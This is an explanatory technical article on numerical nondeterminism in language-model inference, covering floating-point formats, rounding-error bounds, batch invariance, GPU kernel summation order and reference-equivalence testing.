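# Numerical nondeterminism and reference-equivalence testing in language-model inference

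## Number formats, kernels and reference implementations

Numerical nondeterminism in language-model inference is variation in a model's output that comes from the arithmetic alone. The computed numbers differ slightly between runs, even with the same weights, the same prompt and no random sampling. Reference-equivalence testing checks whether a fast implementation of a model agrees closely enough with a slow, simple one for the purpose at hand.

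A model can compute slightly different numbers for the same prompt when it is run in a batch with other prompts, even though those prompts have no mathematical influence on it. For example, one activation (an intermediate number that the model computes between prompt and answer) may be 0.71484 when the prompt is run alone and 0.71875 when it is run in a batch of 16. These are adjacent values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured shifts of this kind in three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights, using batches of 4, 8 and 16. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the vector of activations at the end of the prompt by roughly 1% of its length. A chatbot's user will rarely notice such shifts, but they are more of a concern for a researcher who edits one activation and measures a small change in the output.

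### Floating-point numbers

Computers store fractional numbers in a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, and the rest hold the mantissa, which contains the significant digits. The value is ±1.m × 2^e, where m is the mantissa bits and e is the exponent. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer spacing. Because the number of mantissa bits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two.

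| Format | Exponent bits | Stored mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 11 | 52 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 2.2 × 10^-16 |
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^-7 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| bf16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0078 |

The bit counts for fp64, fp32 and fp16 follow Gao and Harms (2023), in *Half precision wave simulation*, and those for bf16 follow Khatri. A bf16 number is an fp32 number without its last 16 bits, so it has the range of fp32 but only two to three decimal digits of precision. The fp16 format is eight times more precise than bf16 but has a much smaller range. Khatri found that activations in Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, exceeded the fp16 range. As a result, every output score and every activation recorded from the halfway layer onward became "not a number".

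A number format's name does not fully specify the arithmetic. When a GPU multiplies 16-bit matrices, it usually keeps the running sum in fp32 and rounds at the end. But PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021) describes a setting, on by default for bf16, that lets some GPUs round partial sums as well. Another option, TF32, makes the GPU use only the first 10 mantissa bits of each fp32 input, as many as fp16 has. PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplication by default, but anyone who wants a true fp32 reference should check the setting.

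Every addition ends with a rounding step. A decimal toy format with three significant digits shows what gets lost: 1230 + 23.4 is 1253.4, which the format can hold only as 1250. The example comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post of September 2025 by Horace He, which also has the shortest demonstration that the order of additions matters:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20   # gives 0
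0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)   # gives 0.1
```

Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Horace He illustrates this with two Python expressions, which Python computes in fp64. `(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20` gives 0, because neighbouring fp64 numbers near 10^20 are 16,384 apart and adding 0.1 changes nothing. `0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)` gives 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first. Horace He also summed four positive numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact answer is zero, but he got 102 different answers, all within 10^-16 of zero.

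The IEEE 754 standard requires a basic operation to return the exact result rounded to the format, as Gao and Harms explain, so the same additions in the same order and format give the same bits every time. However, the standard does not fix the rounding of exponentials and trigonometric functions, so two mathematical libraries or two generations of GPU can return different last digits for them, as Cankaya (2026) notes in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. If two runs sum the same inputs in the same format and get different results, then either the order of the additions or the points at which the machine rounds changed.

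### What a forward pass computes

A forward pass is one run of the input through the model. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back to the vector, which researchers call the residual stream. A typical layer has an attention block, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. A normalization step comes before each block.

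Normalization rescales the vector. RMSNorm, the common variant, divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies it by a learned weight, so it has to sum the squares of the whole vector. Matrix multiplication computes each output entry as a long sum of products, Σ_k a_ik · b_kj. Attention computes softmax(QK^T/√d)V. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, uses softmax to convert the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the corresponding values. A final matrix multiplication gives the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit.

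A reduction combines many numbers into one, usually by adding them. Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention all contain reductions. The rest of the forward pass operates on each number separately, so it has no summation order that could change.

In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, storing the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Both phases use the same formulas, but the matrices have very different shapes. Cankaya describes prefill as multiplying a matrix whose row count is batch size times prompt length; in decode, the row count is just the batch size. Sixteen prompts of 1,000 tokens make 16,000 rows in prefill and 16 in decode. GPU libraries often use different programs for such different shapes, so a token's activations can depend on the phase in which the model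 processed it.

### Kernels and serving engines

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. An operation can have many valid kernels, which may divide its sum among the GPU's processors in different ways. *MarginGate* (2026) notes that the path for a single request and the path for a batch can both be valid and still produce logits that differ in the last bits. A fused kernel carries out several operations together and keeps the intermediate results in fast on-chip memory. The best-known example, FlashAttention, computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of token-to-token scores.

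The word "kernel" also has a broader use that can mislead. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) use it for the entire program that maps weights and text to logits. They mean something closer to an inference stack, which includes the model code, the kernels in the narrow sense, the scheduler, the number format and the hardware.

The scheduler is part of a serving engine, the software that answers many users with one copy of a model. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, groups requests into batches as they arrive (continuous batching) and stores the KV cache in small pages so that requests of different lengths fit into memory together. Users can neither see nor control the batch size, which depends on traffic. Thinking Machines Lab therefore points out that each user experiences the server as nondeterministic, even though it is deterministic in the sense that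 the same set of requests in the same batches gives the same answers.

### Two meanings of "eager"

Slow and simple implementations often carry the label "eager", which has two separate meanings.

In eager execution, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, typically with a separate kernel. PyTorch can instead compile a stretch of the program, analysing it before running it and possibly fusing or rearranging its operations.

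Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, has a setting that selects the attention code, and "eager" is one of its values. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes "eager" as simple matrix multiplication without any optimization on top. It computes the full table of attention scores, stores it, applies the softmax and multiplies by the values. The default is "sdpa", PyTorch's built-in scaled dot product attention. On NVIDIA GPUs, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, that function automatically picks the fastest available kernel, so a researcher who keeps the default leaves the choice of kernel to PyTorch.

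Execution mode and attention implementation are independent settings. A model can run in PyTorch's eager mode and still call FlashAttention in every layer, and a compiled model can use plain attention. A fully eager reference runs in eager mode with plain attention and no batching scheduler.

Plain eager attention code is not necessarily more accurate than a fused kernel. In bf16, the eager code rounds the attention scores and their softmax to bf16 before the second multiplication, whereas fused kernels keep these values in fp32. Wu and Xu found that the two versions' logits agree to within 0.0001 when everything runs in fp32, but differ much more in bf16. PyTorch includes another plain version among the options behind "sdpa", and by default it converts 16-bit inputs to fp32 before running that code. A description of a test against eager attention is therefore incomplete unless it names the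 number format and the code. An eager reference is useful because a person can read it line by line and check it against the model's published design.

### Determinism, batch invariance and reference equivalence

People who ask whether an inference stack is "reproducible" may have any of three properties in mind.

Run-to-run determinism means that the same input in the same configuration always gives bit-identical output. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes a "run-to-run" setting for reductions that guarantees equal results for the same input, launch settings and GPU, and a separate, slower setting that guarantees equal results across different GPUs. Cankaya tested whole models in vLLM and Transformers and got bit-identical results from repeated runs when the GPU model, software versions, number format with its kernel variant, division of work among GPUs and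 batch size were all fixed. Two physical cards of the same type also gave identical results.

The exceptions in Cankaya's tests were certain models with weights compressed to integers, where one kernel added partial results in whatever order the processors finished. Thinking Machines Lab holds that the forward pass of a language model needs no such unordered additions and is deterministic from run to run. That is true of most stacks, but *BlockLock* (2026) reports a counterexample with uncompressed weights and default software. On an NVIDIA H100, with one prompt, a batch size of one and greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B produced two different texts in four runs when it used the default attention code from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. With that code disabled, repeated runs matched bit for bit. Run-to-run determinism is therefore a reasonable expectation, and testing it takes little compute.

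Batch invariance means that a request's result is bitwise identical whatever other requests share its batch. This is a stronger requirement than run-to-run determinism, and standard libraries do not guarantee it. According to PyTorch's documentation, the first element of a batched matrix product may differ bitwise from the product of the first elements alone, although the two are mathematically identical. Khatri notes that PyTorch's deterministic mode removes variation between runs of the same shape but not the dependence on batch size. This dependence does not leak information between users. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other requests in a batch could change a result, but their text never did.

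Reference equivalence means that a stack's outputs agree with those of a chosen reference within a stated tolerance when both use the same weights and tokens. The difference can be measured as the largest gap between corresponding logits, or as the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The tokens must match because if each stack generates freely and they pick different tokens at some point, every later comparison is between different texts. Testers avoid this by feeding both stacks a fixed sequence of tokens, a method called teacher forcing.

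*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions with logits in bf16. Repeating a run in batches of eight reproduced every score exactly on the 11 questions checked, so the stack was deterministic from run to run, at least on that small sample. It was not batch-invariant. On 225 questions, switching from batches of eight to single sequences changed the answer options' scores by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75, and changed five or six answers, depending on the method of answering.

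Whether the batched run is equivalent to the single-sequence run, taken here as the reference, depends on the tolerance. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart at the size of these logits. The batched run fails with a tolerance of one such step, because the median difference is twice as large, but it passes on every question with a tolerance of 2. The paper compares total scores, in which gains and losses partly cancel, and treats differences of up to three questions as its noise floor, meaning the size of difference that numerical variation alone produces in a given measurement.

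Bit-for-bit repeatability and correctness are separate properties. An engine with a wrong constant in its normalization code can return the same wrong results, bit for bit, in every run and every batch. A stack whose last bits vary from run to run can still stay well within a sensible tolerance of its reference.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is an experiment on the inside of a model. A researcher replaces an internal activation in one run with the value from another run and measures how the output changes. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the French prompt and saves the residual stream at one layer and one token, then runs the Italian prompt and overwrites the same spot with the saved vector. The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If the patch moves it most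 of the way from its Italian value to its French value, that spot carries information about the country. Many patches move it only slightly. (Wu and Xu use the same phrase for something else, the gap between the logits that two stacks give the same token.)

Such an experiment needs access to the activations, which are easy to get from an eager implementation. vLLM's public interface exposes only the log probabilities of tokens, as Cankaya notes, and getting the activations takes workarounds that tend to break between versions. Number formats and batch size also affect the measurement. If both logits lie between 16 and 32 and the model returns them in bf16, their difference can only be a multiple of 0.125, so a true effect of 0.05 is measured as either 0 or 0.125. If the patched prompt ran in a batch of 16 while the unpatched one ran alone, the measured effect also includes the effect of changing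 the batch size.

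## What rounding-error theory predicts

Rounding-error theory estimates how far a computed result can lie from the exact one. For a language model, it can be used to estimate roughly how much the results should differ when the summation order changes. It also explains why a number format that is harmless in one model can cause severe errors in another.

### Unit roundoff

The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that a single rounding to the nearest number can cause. For binary formats, the definition that Bhola and Duraisamy (2024), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic*, use comes to u = ½ · 2^(1−p). Here p is the number of significant bits, which is one more than the number of stored mantissa bits because the leading bit is always 1 and needs no storage. As long as the result stays within the format's range, every addition then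 satisfies

computed(x + y) = (x + y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

and the same holds for subtraction, multiplication and division.

| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff | Gap between neighbours from 16 to 32 | Gap from 1,024 to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 | 0.0000019 | 0.00012 |
| fp16 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 0.00049 | 0.016 | 1 |
| bf16 | 8 | 2^-8 ≈ 0.0039 | 0.125 | 8 |

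One rounding can move a value by up to half a gap.

### Sums of many numbers

Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, each of which rounds its result. Hallman and Ipsen (2022) show in *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* that to first order the total error is Σ s_k δ_k, where s_k is the exact partial sum at the k-th addition and δ_k is that addition's relative rounding error. Adding the numbers in a different order changes the partial sums and therefore the error.

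The bound on this error depends on how many additions a single input passes through. In sequential summation the first number passes through all n − 1 of them. In a tree, which adds the numbers in pairs and then adds the pairs' sums in pairs, each number passes through only about log₂ n. Hallman and Ipsen call the largest such count the height h and derive, to first order,

|error| ≤ h · u · Σ|x_i|.

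For 4,096 numbers in fp32, the bound on rounding error is 0.024% of Σ|x_i| for a sequential sum and 0.00007% for a tree of height 12. In bf16, the bound is 4.7% for the tree and 1,600% for the sequential sum, which is too loose to be useful. Sequential sums in bf16 can have large errors. For example, when 4,096 ones are added sequentially, the total stops growing at 256, because the next bf16 number is 258 and 257 rounds back to 256, while the tree returns exactly 4,096.

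These bounds are relative to Σ|x_i|, which can be much larger than the sum itself. If the 4,096 numbers have equal size and random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically around 64 times the size of one number. The same absolute error is then about 64 times larger relative to the sum than it would be if all the signs agreed.

Real rounding errors can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. When Hallman and Ipsen treat the errors as random with mean zero, the bound grows with √h instead of h. According to *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021), error growth proportional to √n · u has been a rule of thumb for decades. The paper's probabilistic bounds matched the growth rate in experiments but were about ten times too large. The square-root growth is proved for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, but it is only a rule of thumb for the ordinary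 rounding that computers use.

The rule can fail when all the terms have the same sign. In the experiments in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019), the probabilistic bound was at least 100 times tighter than the worst-case bound for vectors with mixed signs, but the actual error exceeded the probabilistic bound for very long vectors whose entries all had the same sign. RMSNorm sums squares, which are never negative, but it adds only a few thousand of them, while the experiments used up to 100 million terms.

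### Accumulating in fp32 and rounding to bf16

Most 16-bit matrix kernels keep the running sum in fp32 and round only the total. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, describe this as established practice, in which inputs can be coarse but running sums need a wider format. The wider format prevents swamping, in which small terms vanish into a large total, as they did above. The multiplications add no error because a product of two bf16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits and fp32 holds 24. For fp16 inputs, *Rounding Error Analysis of Mixed Precision Block Householder QR Algorithms* (2019) likewise identifies the summation and the final conversion as the only sources of rounding error, as long as results stay within the format's range.

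For a sum of 4,096 products with mixed signs, the rule of thumb gives an fp32 error of about 64 × 2^-24, or 4 × 10^-6 of the result. The final conversion can add an error of 0.4%, about a thousand times as much.

The conversion also hides most changes in summation order. Two orders give slightly different fp32 totals, but both totals usually round to the same bf16 number. The outputs differ only if the midpoint between two neighbouring bf16 numbers lies between the totals, and then they differ by a full bf16 step, which is 0.4% to 0.8% of the value. With totals 4 × 10^-6 apart and steps of about 0.55% on average, this should happen to roughly one output in 1,400, or three entries in a vector of 4,096.

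Those three entries are among the 4,096 inputs to the next matrix multiplication, where a one-step change in each shifts every fp32 total by about 1.5 × 10^-4 of its size. That shift is about 40 times the original difference and enough to push around 110 outputs across a rounding boundary. After one more multiplication, close to 700 outputs change. This estimate assumes independent errors and terms of similar size, and it leaves out normalization, attention and the residual stream, so the counts are only illustrative. But it shows how a difference caused by reordering can grow from the scale of fp32 errors to the scale of bf16 steps within a few operations. Khatri measured a shift of roughly 1% in whole models, which is of the same order as a bf16 step.

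On NVIDIA GPUs, "accumulates in fp32" is only an approximate description, because the matrix units, known as tensor cores, do not follow the standard rules for fp32 addition. In *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) determined the rounding mode, internal precision and order of accumulation for three generations of tensor cores and built a formal model of them. They used the model to compare two published methods for getting fp32 accuracy out of fp16 units, and found that the newer method, which was designed to be more accurate, was less accurate for certain inputs.

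### Logits with a large shared offset

Near 20, bf16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding can move a logit by up to 0.0625. Above 1,024, they are 8 apart and the error can reach 4. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged in exact arithmetic, but in bf16 a large constant leaves fewer significant bits to distinguish one token's logit from another's.

*Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin, 2026) reports an extreme case in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The model's validation loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, was 4.55 nats in fp32 and 6.68 nats in bf16, a rise in perplexity from about 95 to about 800. The median logit was 1,061, and the two highest logits typically differed by 0.73. Adjacent bf16 values near 1,061 are 8 apart, so the leading candidates usually round to the same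 number and their ranking is lost.

Salishev and colleagues also traced the increase in loss to its sources. With weights in bf16 but arithmetic in fp32, the loss was 4.56 nats, so rounding the weights had almost no effect. The final matrix multiplication, which produces the logits, accounted for 1.7 nats of the 2.1-nat increase, and attention for the other 0.4. The original and converted models were affected alike, and the results repeated exactly between runs, so neither a comparison of the two models in bf16 nor a check for run-to-run determinism would have detected the problem. In the same study, bf16 changed the accuracy of DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier, by less than half a percentage point.

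An easy check for this problem is to compare the bf16 step at the size of the median logit with the usual gap between the top two logits. If the step is larger, the stack should compute the logits in fp32 or remove the offset before rounding. Subtracting the average output-weight vector from every token's weights, in high precision, removes the average logit and leaves the exact probabilities unchanged.

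### From logit errors to KL divergence

Suppose a second stack produces logits z_k + e_k where the first produced z_k. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, use this model for the gap between training and inference engines. If the first stack gives token k the probability p_k, the second gives token a the log-probability

log p′_a = log p_a + e_a − log Σ_k p_k exp(e_k).

The KL divergence is the average of log p_a − log p′_a, weighted by p_a:

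KL = log Σ_k p_k exp(e_k) − Σ_k p_k e_k.

For small errors, the first term is approximately the weighted mean of e plus half its weighted variance. The means cancel, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ Var_p(e),

where the variance weights each token's error by its probability. An error common to all tokens has no variance and therefore no effect, in agreement with the softmax's indifference to a shared offset.

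Suppose the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected variance is 0.02² · (1 − Σ p_k²), which is at most 0.0004, so the KL divergence averages at most about 0.0002 nats. The average is 0.0001 nats if two tokens have probability one half each, and only about 0.000004 if one token has 99%, because the other tokens share just 1% of the probability.

If no logit error exceeds ε, Hoeffding's lemma also gives a strict limit, KL ≤ ε²/2, which holds however large ε is. Rounding logits between 16 and 32 to bf16 therefore causes a KL divergence of at most 0.002 nats. For logits between 1,024 and 2,048, the limit is 8 nats.

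Treating the logit errors as independent is a simplification, because much of the error comes from a shift in the final activation vector, which the output matrix spreads over the whole vocabulary. Tokens with similar output weights therefore get similar errors, and any error shared by the likely tokens leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

Even when the KL divergence is small, the log-probabilities of single tokens can change by more. Li and colleagues show that for small ε the log-probability of a token with probability p changes by at most about 2ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.0625, this limit is 0.00125 for a token with probability 99% but nearly 0.125 for a very rare one. The log-probability of an unlikely answer is therefore likely to be noisier than one would expect from the KL divergence.

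### When the top token changes

Greedy decoding can turn small differences in logits into different text. Suppose token a leads token b by a margin m = z_a − z_b in the first stack, and the second stack's logits differ from the first's by errors e_a and e_b. The second stack ranks b above a if e_b − e_a > m. If neither error exceeds ε in magnitude, this cannot happen when m > 2ε.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference e_b − e_a has a standard deviation of about 0.028. A margin of 0.02 then flips in 24% of cases, a margin of 0.05 in about 4%, and a margin of 0.1 in about one in 5,000.

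The overall flip rate depends on how often a model comes close to a tie. If 1% of token positions have a margin below 0.1 and these margins are spread evenly, about one position in 900 should flip. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then contain at least one flip about two times in three. So two stacks can have a KL divergence of at most 0.0002 nats per token and still give different long answers to most prompts. Comparing texts generated without teacher forcing is therefore a poor measure of numerical agreement.

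### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models also make discrete choices inside the network. Some or all of their layers contain many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the router scores every expert and keeps the k highest, and the layer outputs Σ w_i E_i(x), the sum of the chosen experts' outputs weighted by their scores. Many models rescale the chosen scores to sum to one.

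For top-k selection, the margin condition applies to the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th scores. Salishev and colleagues prove that when attention keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, the selection cannot change if this gap exceeds twice the largest change in any score. The same argument holds for selecting experts.

When a rounding error does change the selection, the size of the effect depends little on the size of the error. Suppose k = 2, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the second and third experts are almost tied. An error in the last bit can swap them, and 40% of the weight in the layer's output then goes to a different expert. The resulting change can be far larger than any rounding error, unless the two experts compute similar things for this token. A model with 32 such layers makes 32,000 selections on a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so even a swap rate of one in 10,000 means about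 three swaps per prompt. Teacher forcing does not prevent these swaps, because it fixes the tokens but not the routing.

The *Special Cases* page in the documentation of TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, warns about this effect. The library's developers compared their version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, with the default implementation in half precision and found that the absolute errors of the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. This is small compared with the gap between adjacent bf16 values near 20, but a standard deviation over all logits is a poor measure of the error on the few tokens whose experts changed. The page recommends using higher precision or loading the original weights without the library's preprocessing.

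### Bounds for a whole network

Theory is much weaker on the typical error of a complete model. Budzinskiy and colleagues derive a worst-case bound for transformer inference and find that stability depends on the size of the weights and on how the residual stream grows from layer to layer. They also find that RMSNorm is numerically stable for every input, whereas the error of LayerNorm, an older variant that first subtracts the mean, depends on the entries around an unusually large one. Their analysis leaves out mixture-of-experts layers and the KV cache, and they call worst-case bounds conservative compared with average-case ones.

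A worst-case bound for a deep network must assume that every rounding error points in the most damaging direction and that every later block amplifies it as much as possible. These amplification factors multiply, so if each of the 64 attention and feed-forward blocks in a 32-layer model could magnify an error by up to 1.5, the combined bound would be a factor of about 2 × 10^11. Errors in working models grow far less than this. Even for a single matrix multiplication on tensor cores, Bhola and Duraisamy found that probabilistic bounds were nearly ten times tighter than worst-case ones.

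Average-case theory could close the gap, but according to Budzinskiy and colleagues it is still at an early stage for nonlinear functions such as softmax and needs extra assumptions about how the errors behave. For now, the logit error in the formulas for KL divergence and token flips has to be measured on the model in question.

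## How batch size, GPU layout and kernel choice change a single operation

A model's logit error builds up over hundreds of operations, so its causes are easier to see in a single one. Thinking Machines Lab published two short tests of matrix multiplication for this purpose.

The first test multiplies two random 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in bf16 on a GPU and then repeats the multiplication 1,000 times. Every repeat matches the first result bit for bit.

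The second test, in fp32, multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then multiplies the first row on its own and compares the two results for that row. In exact arithmetic they would be identical, because each output row depends only on the matching input row, but the largest difference between them is 1669.25. The script gives the same figure every time on the same GPU and PyTorch version, so this operation is deterministic from run to run but not batch-invariant.

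The difference is so large because the entries of both matrices rise evenly from −1,000 to 1,000. All entries in the first row of the first matrix are therefore close to −1,000, while every column of the second matrix climbs from about −1,000 to about 1,000, so the products start near 10^6 and end near −10^6. Added in order, they reach a partial sum of about 10^9 and then almost cancel, leaving results no larger than about 1.7 million. Just below 10^9, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 64 apart, so 1669.25 is about 26 steps at the peak of the sum. By the square-root rule of thumb, adding the 4,096 products one after another typically gives an error of around 1,000, so a difference of this size can arise without a mistake in either version. It is at least 0.1% of the final result. In a real model, positive and negative products are usually mixed, so the partial sums do not grow to hundreds of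 times the final total and the relative difference is much smaller.

### Atomic additions

Some GPU kernels use atomic additions, which let many processors add to the same memory location without losing any contribution. If 100 processors each add one number to a shared total this way, the hardware guarantees that all 100 additions happen but not their order, so the total can differ between runs with identical inputs. A common explanation for nondeterminism is that all GPU work behaves like this, with thousands of threads running at once and their results added in whatever order they finish. But in the first test above, the GPU also ran many threads at once, and the result never changed.

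Thinking Machines Lab gives two reasons why inference kernels rarely need atomic additions. First, there are often enough separate sums to keep the GPU busy. With 500 vectors to sum, each processor can sum whole vectors on its own. Second, a kernel can split a sum and still combine the parts in a fixed order. For example, five processors can each add 20 of 100 numbers, and a short final step can then add the five partial sums in that order.

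The explanation does hold for some operations. PyTorch's `scatter_add`, which adds values at positions given by a list of indices, is much slower without atomic additions. The backward pass of FlashAttention, which computes gradients during training, is also much slower without them. The usual version of this pass in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, avoids atomics but does 40% more arithmetic. The explanation also holds during inference for the integer-weight kernel in Cankaya's tests.

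### How a GPU divides a sum

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reduction as a tree whose leaves are the inputs and whose branching points are additions. Two kernels that use the same arithmetic return the same bits if their trees match. Swapping the two numbers in an addition doesn't change the result, because a + b and b + a round to the same number.

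Within one processor, a GPU builds this tree in three levels. Each thread first adds the numbers in its own registers. The threads of a warp, a group of 32 on NVIDIA GPUs, then combine their totals by exchanging them directly. Finally, the warps combine their totals through the processor's shared memory. When several processors work on the same sum, combining their totals adds a fourth level.

With two threads, a kernel might add eight numbers as

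(((x₁ + x₂) + x₃) + x₄) + (((x₅ + x₆) + x₇) + x₈),

and with four threads as

((x₁ + x₂) + (x₃ + x₄)) + ((x₅ + x₆) + (x₇ + x₈)).

Changing the number of threads, inputs per thread or warps can change the tree. But in a 16-input example from Yang and colleagues, doubling the number of threads gives the same result. Some other settings affect only speed. Loading data several steps ahead doesn't change the order of additions, and neither does reserving some warps for copying, as long as the compiler doesn't redistribute the arithmetic among the remaining warps.

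### RMSNorm

RMSNorm computes one sum of squares for each token's row of activations. In a large batch, each processor can take whole rows, and going from 200 rows to 2,000 gives each processor more rows without changing how each one is summed. In a small batch, assigning whole rows leaves some processors idle. A fast kernel may then split each row among several processors, which changes how the additions are grouped.

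*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and a GPU with two processors. When the row is alone, one processor computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel adds the two results. In a batch of four rows, one processor adds the whole row from left to right. If the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4 and the format holds three significant digits, the split version gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. The unsplit version gives 1000, because the total rounds from 1004 back to 1000 after each 4 is added.

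In a real RMSNorm kernel, the effect is tiny. The kernel normally works in fp32, and a different sum changes only one number, the root mean square. If the sum of squares changes by one part in ten million, roughly one fp32 step, the root mean square changes by half as much. Each output then has about a one in 110,000 chance of rounding to a different bf16 number, so about one in 27 vectors of 4,096 entries changes. But a 32-layer model with two normalizations per layer and one at the end performs 65 per token, so two or three entries change per token, before counting any differences from the matrix multiplications.

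### Matrix multiplication

A matrix multiplication kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles. In the simplest scheme, one processor computes every sum in a tile from start to finish. The number of terms in each sum is the inner dimension, usually called K. In decode, a batch of 16 tokens and a layer with 4,096 outputs give only 32 tiles of 128 × 128, while an NVIDIA H100 has 132 processors.

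Split-K creates more parallel work by dividing each sum into parts. With K = 4,096 and four splits, one processor adds products 1 to 1,024, the next adds 1,025 to 2,048, and so on. A final step combines the four partial sums. The 32 tiles become 128 pieces of work, and every output has a different tree than it would without splitting. A library uses the matrix shapes to determine whether to split and into how many parts. In decode, another user's request changes those shapes and can therefore change the tree.

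A split-K kernel is also nondeterministic from run to run if it combines its partial sums with atomic additions, because their order then varies with thread scheduling. If it combines the partial sums in a fixed order, its result depends on the matrix shapes but not on timing. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, say that the order varies with thread scheduling, which is true only of kernels that use atomic additions.

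Stream-K, a related method, divides the total work evenly among the processors instead of cutting every tile the same way. If four processors share five tiles, each does one and a quarter tiles of work. The first processor computes tile 1 and the first quarter of the sums in tile 2. The second finishes tile 2 and does the first half of tile 3, and so on. Tiles 1 and 5 stay whole, while the cuts in tiles 2, 3 and 4 fall at one quarter, one half and three quarters. A row's result can therefore depend on its place in the batch as well as on the batch size.

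The choice of hardware instruction can also change the result. A tensor-core instruction multiplies small blocks of the two matrices and adds the products to a running total. One common instruction on the H100 covers 64 rows, 128 columns and 16 products per output. If the batch is much smaller than the instruction's block, most of the work is wasted, so libraries switch to an instruction with a smaller block. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually avoid tensor cores.

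Yang and colleagues assume that for 16-bit inputs each instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once, when it updates the running total. With K = 4,096 and 16 products per instruction, each output is then rounded 256 times. Arithmetic without tensor cores rounds 4,096 times if it combines each multiplication with the following addition, and up to twice as often if it does not. To test their account, they reconstructed the arithmetic of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, in Triton. Leaving aside a bug they found in cuBLAS, their kernels matched it bit for bit in every test on three types of NVIDIA GPU. This is good evidence that they identified the details that determine the result, at least for the GPUs and kernels they tested.

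### Attention

Attention uses two kinds of sum. The sum that produces the scores has a fixed length, but the weighted sum over the values gets longer as the text grows and is harder to keep in a fixed order.

A FlashAttention kernel goes through the keys in blocks. For each query, it keeps the largest score so far, a running sum of exponentials and a running weighted sum of values. When a block contains a new largest score, the kernel rescales both running sums before adding the block's contribution. Moving the boundaries between blocks therefore changes the order of the additions and when the kernel rescales and rounds.

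During prefill there are many queries, so each processor can take some of them and go through all their keys. During decode, each sequence has only one new query, so dividing a small batch this way would leave most of the GPU idle. Kernels then divide the keys and values among processors, a method called split-KV or FlashDecoding. With 1,000 keys and four splits, each processor handles 250 keys, and a final step rescales and combines the four partial results. The kernel needs fewer splits when the batch contains more requests.

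Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, show the relevant lines of one such kernel. To set the number of splits, it divides a target number of work units by eight times the batch size and rounds up. For long contexts the target is 528, which gives five splits at a batch size of 16, two at 64 and one at 66 or more. They examined 131 published kernels written by AI agents, of which 83 had a batch dimension, and confirmed that 19 of the 83 were not batch-invariant. The usual acceptance test for such kernels would not detect this, because it only checks that their results match a reference within a tolerance.

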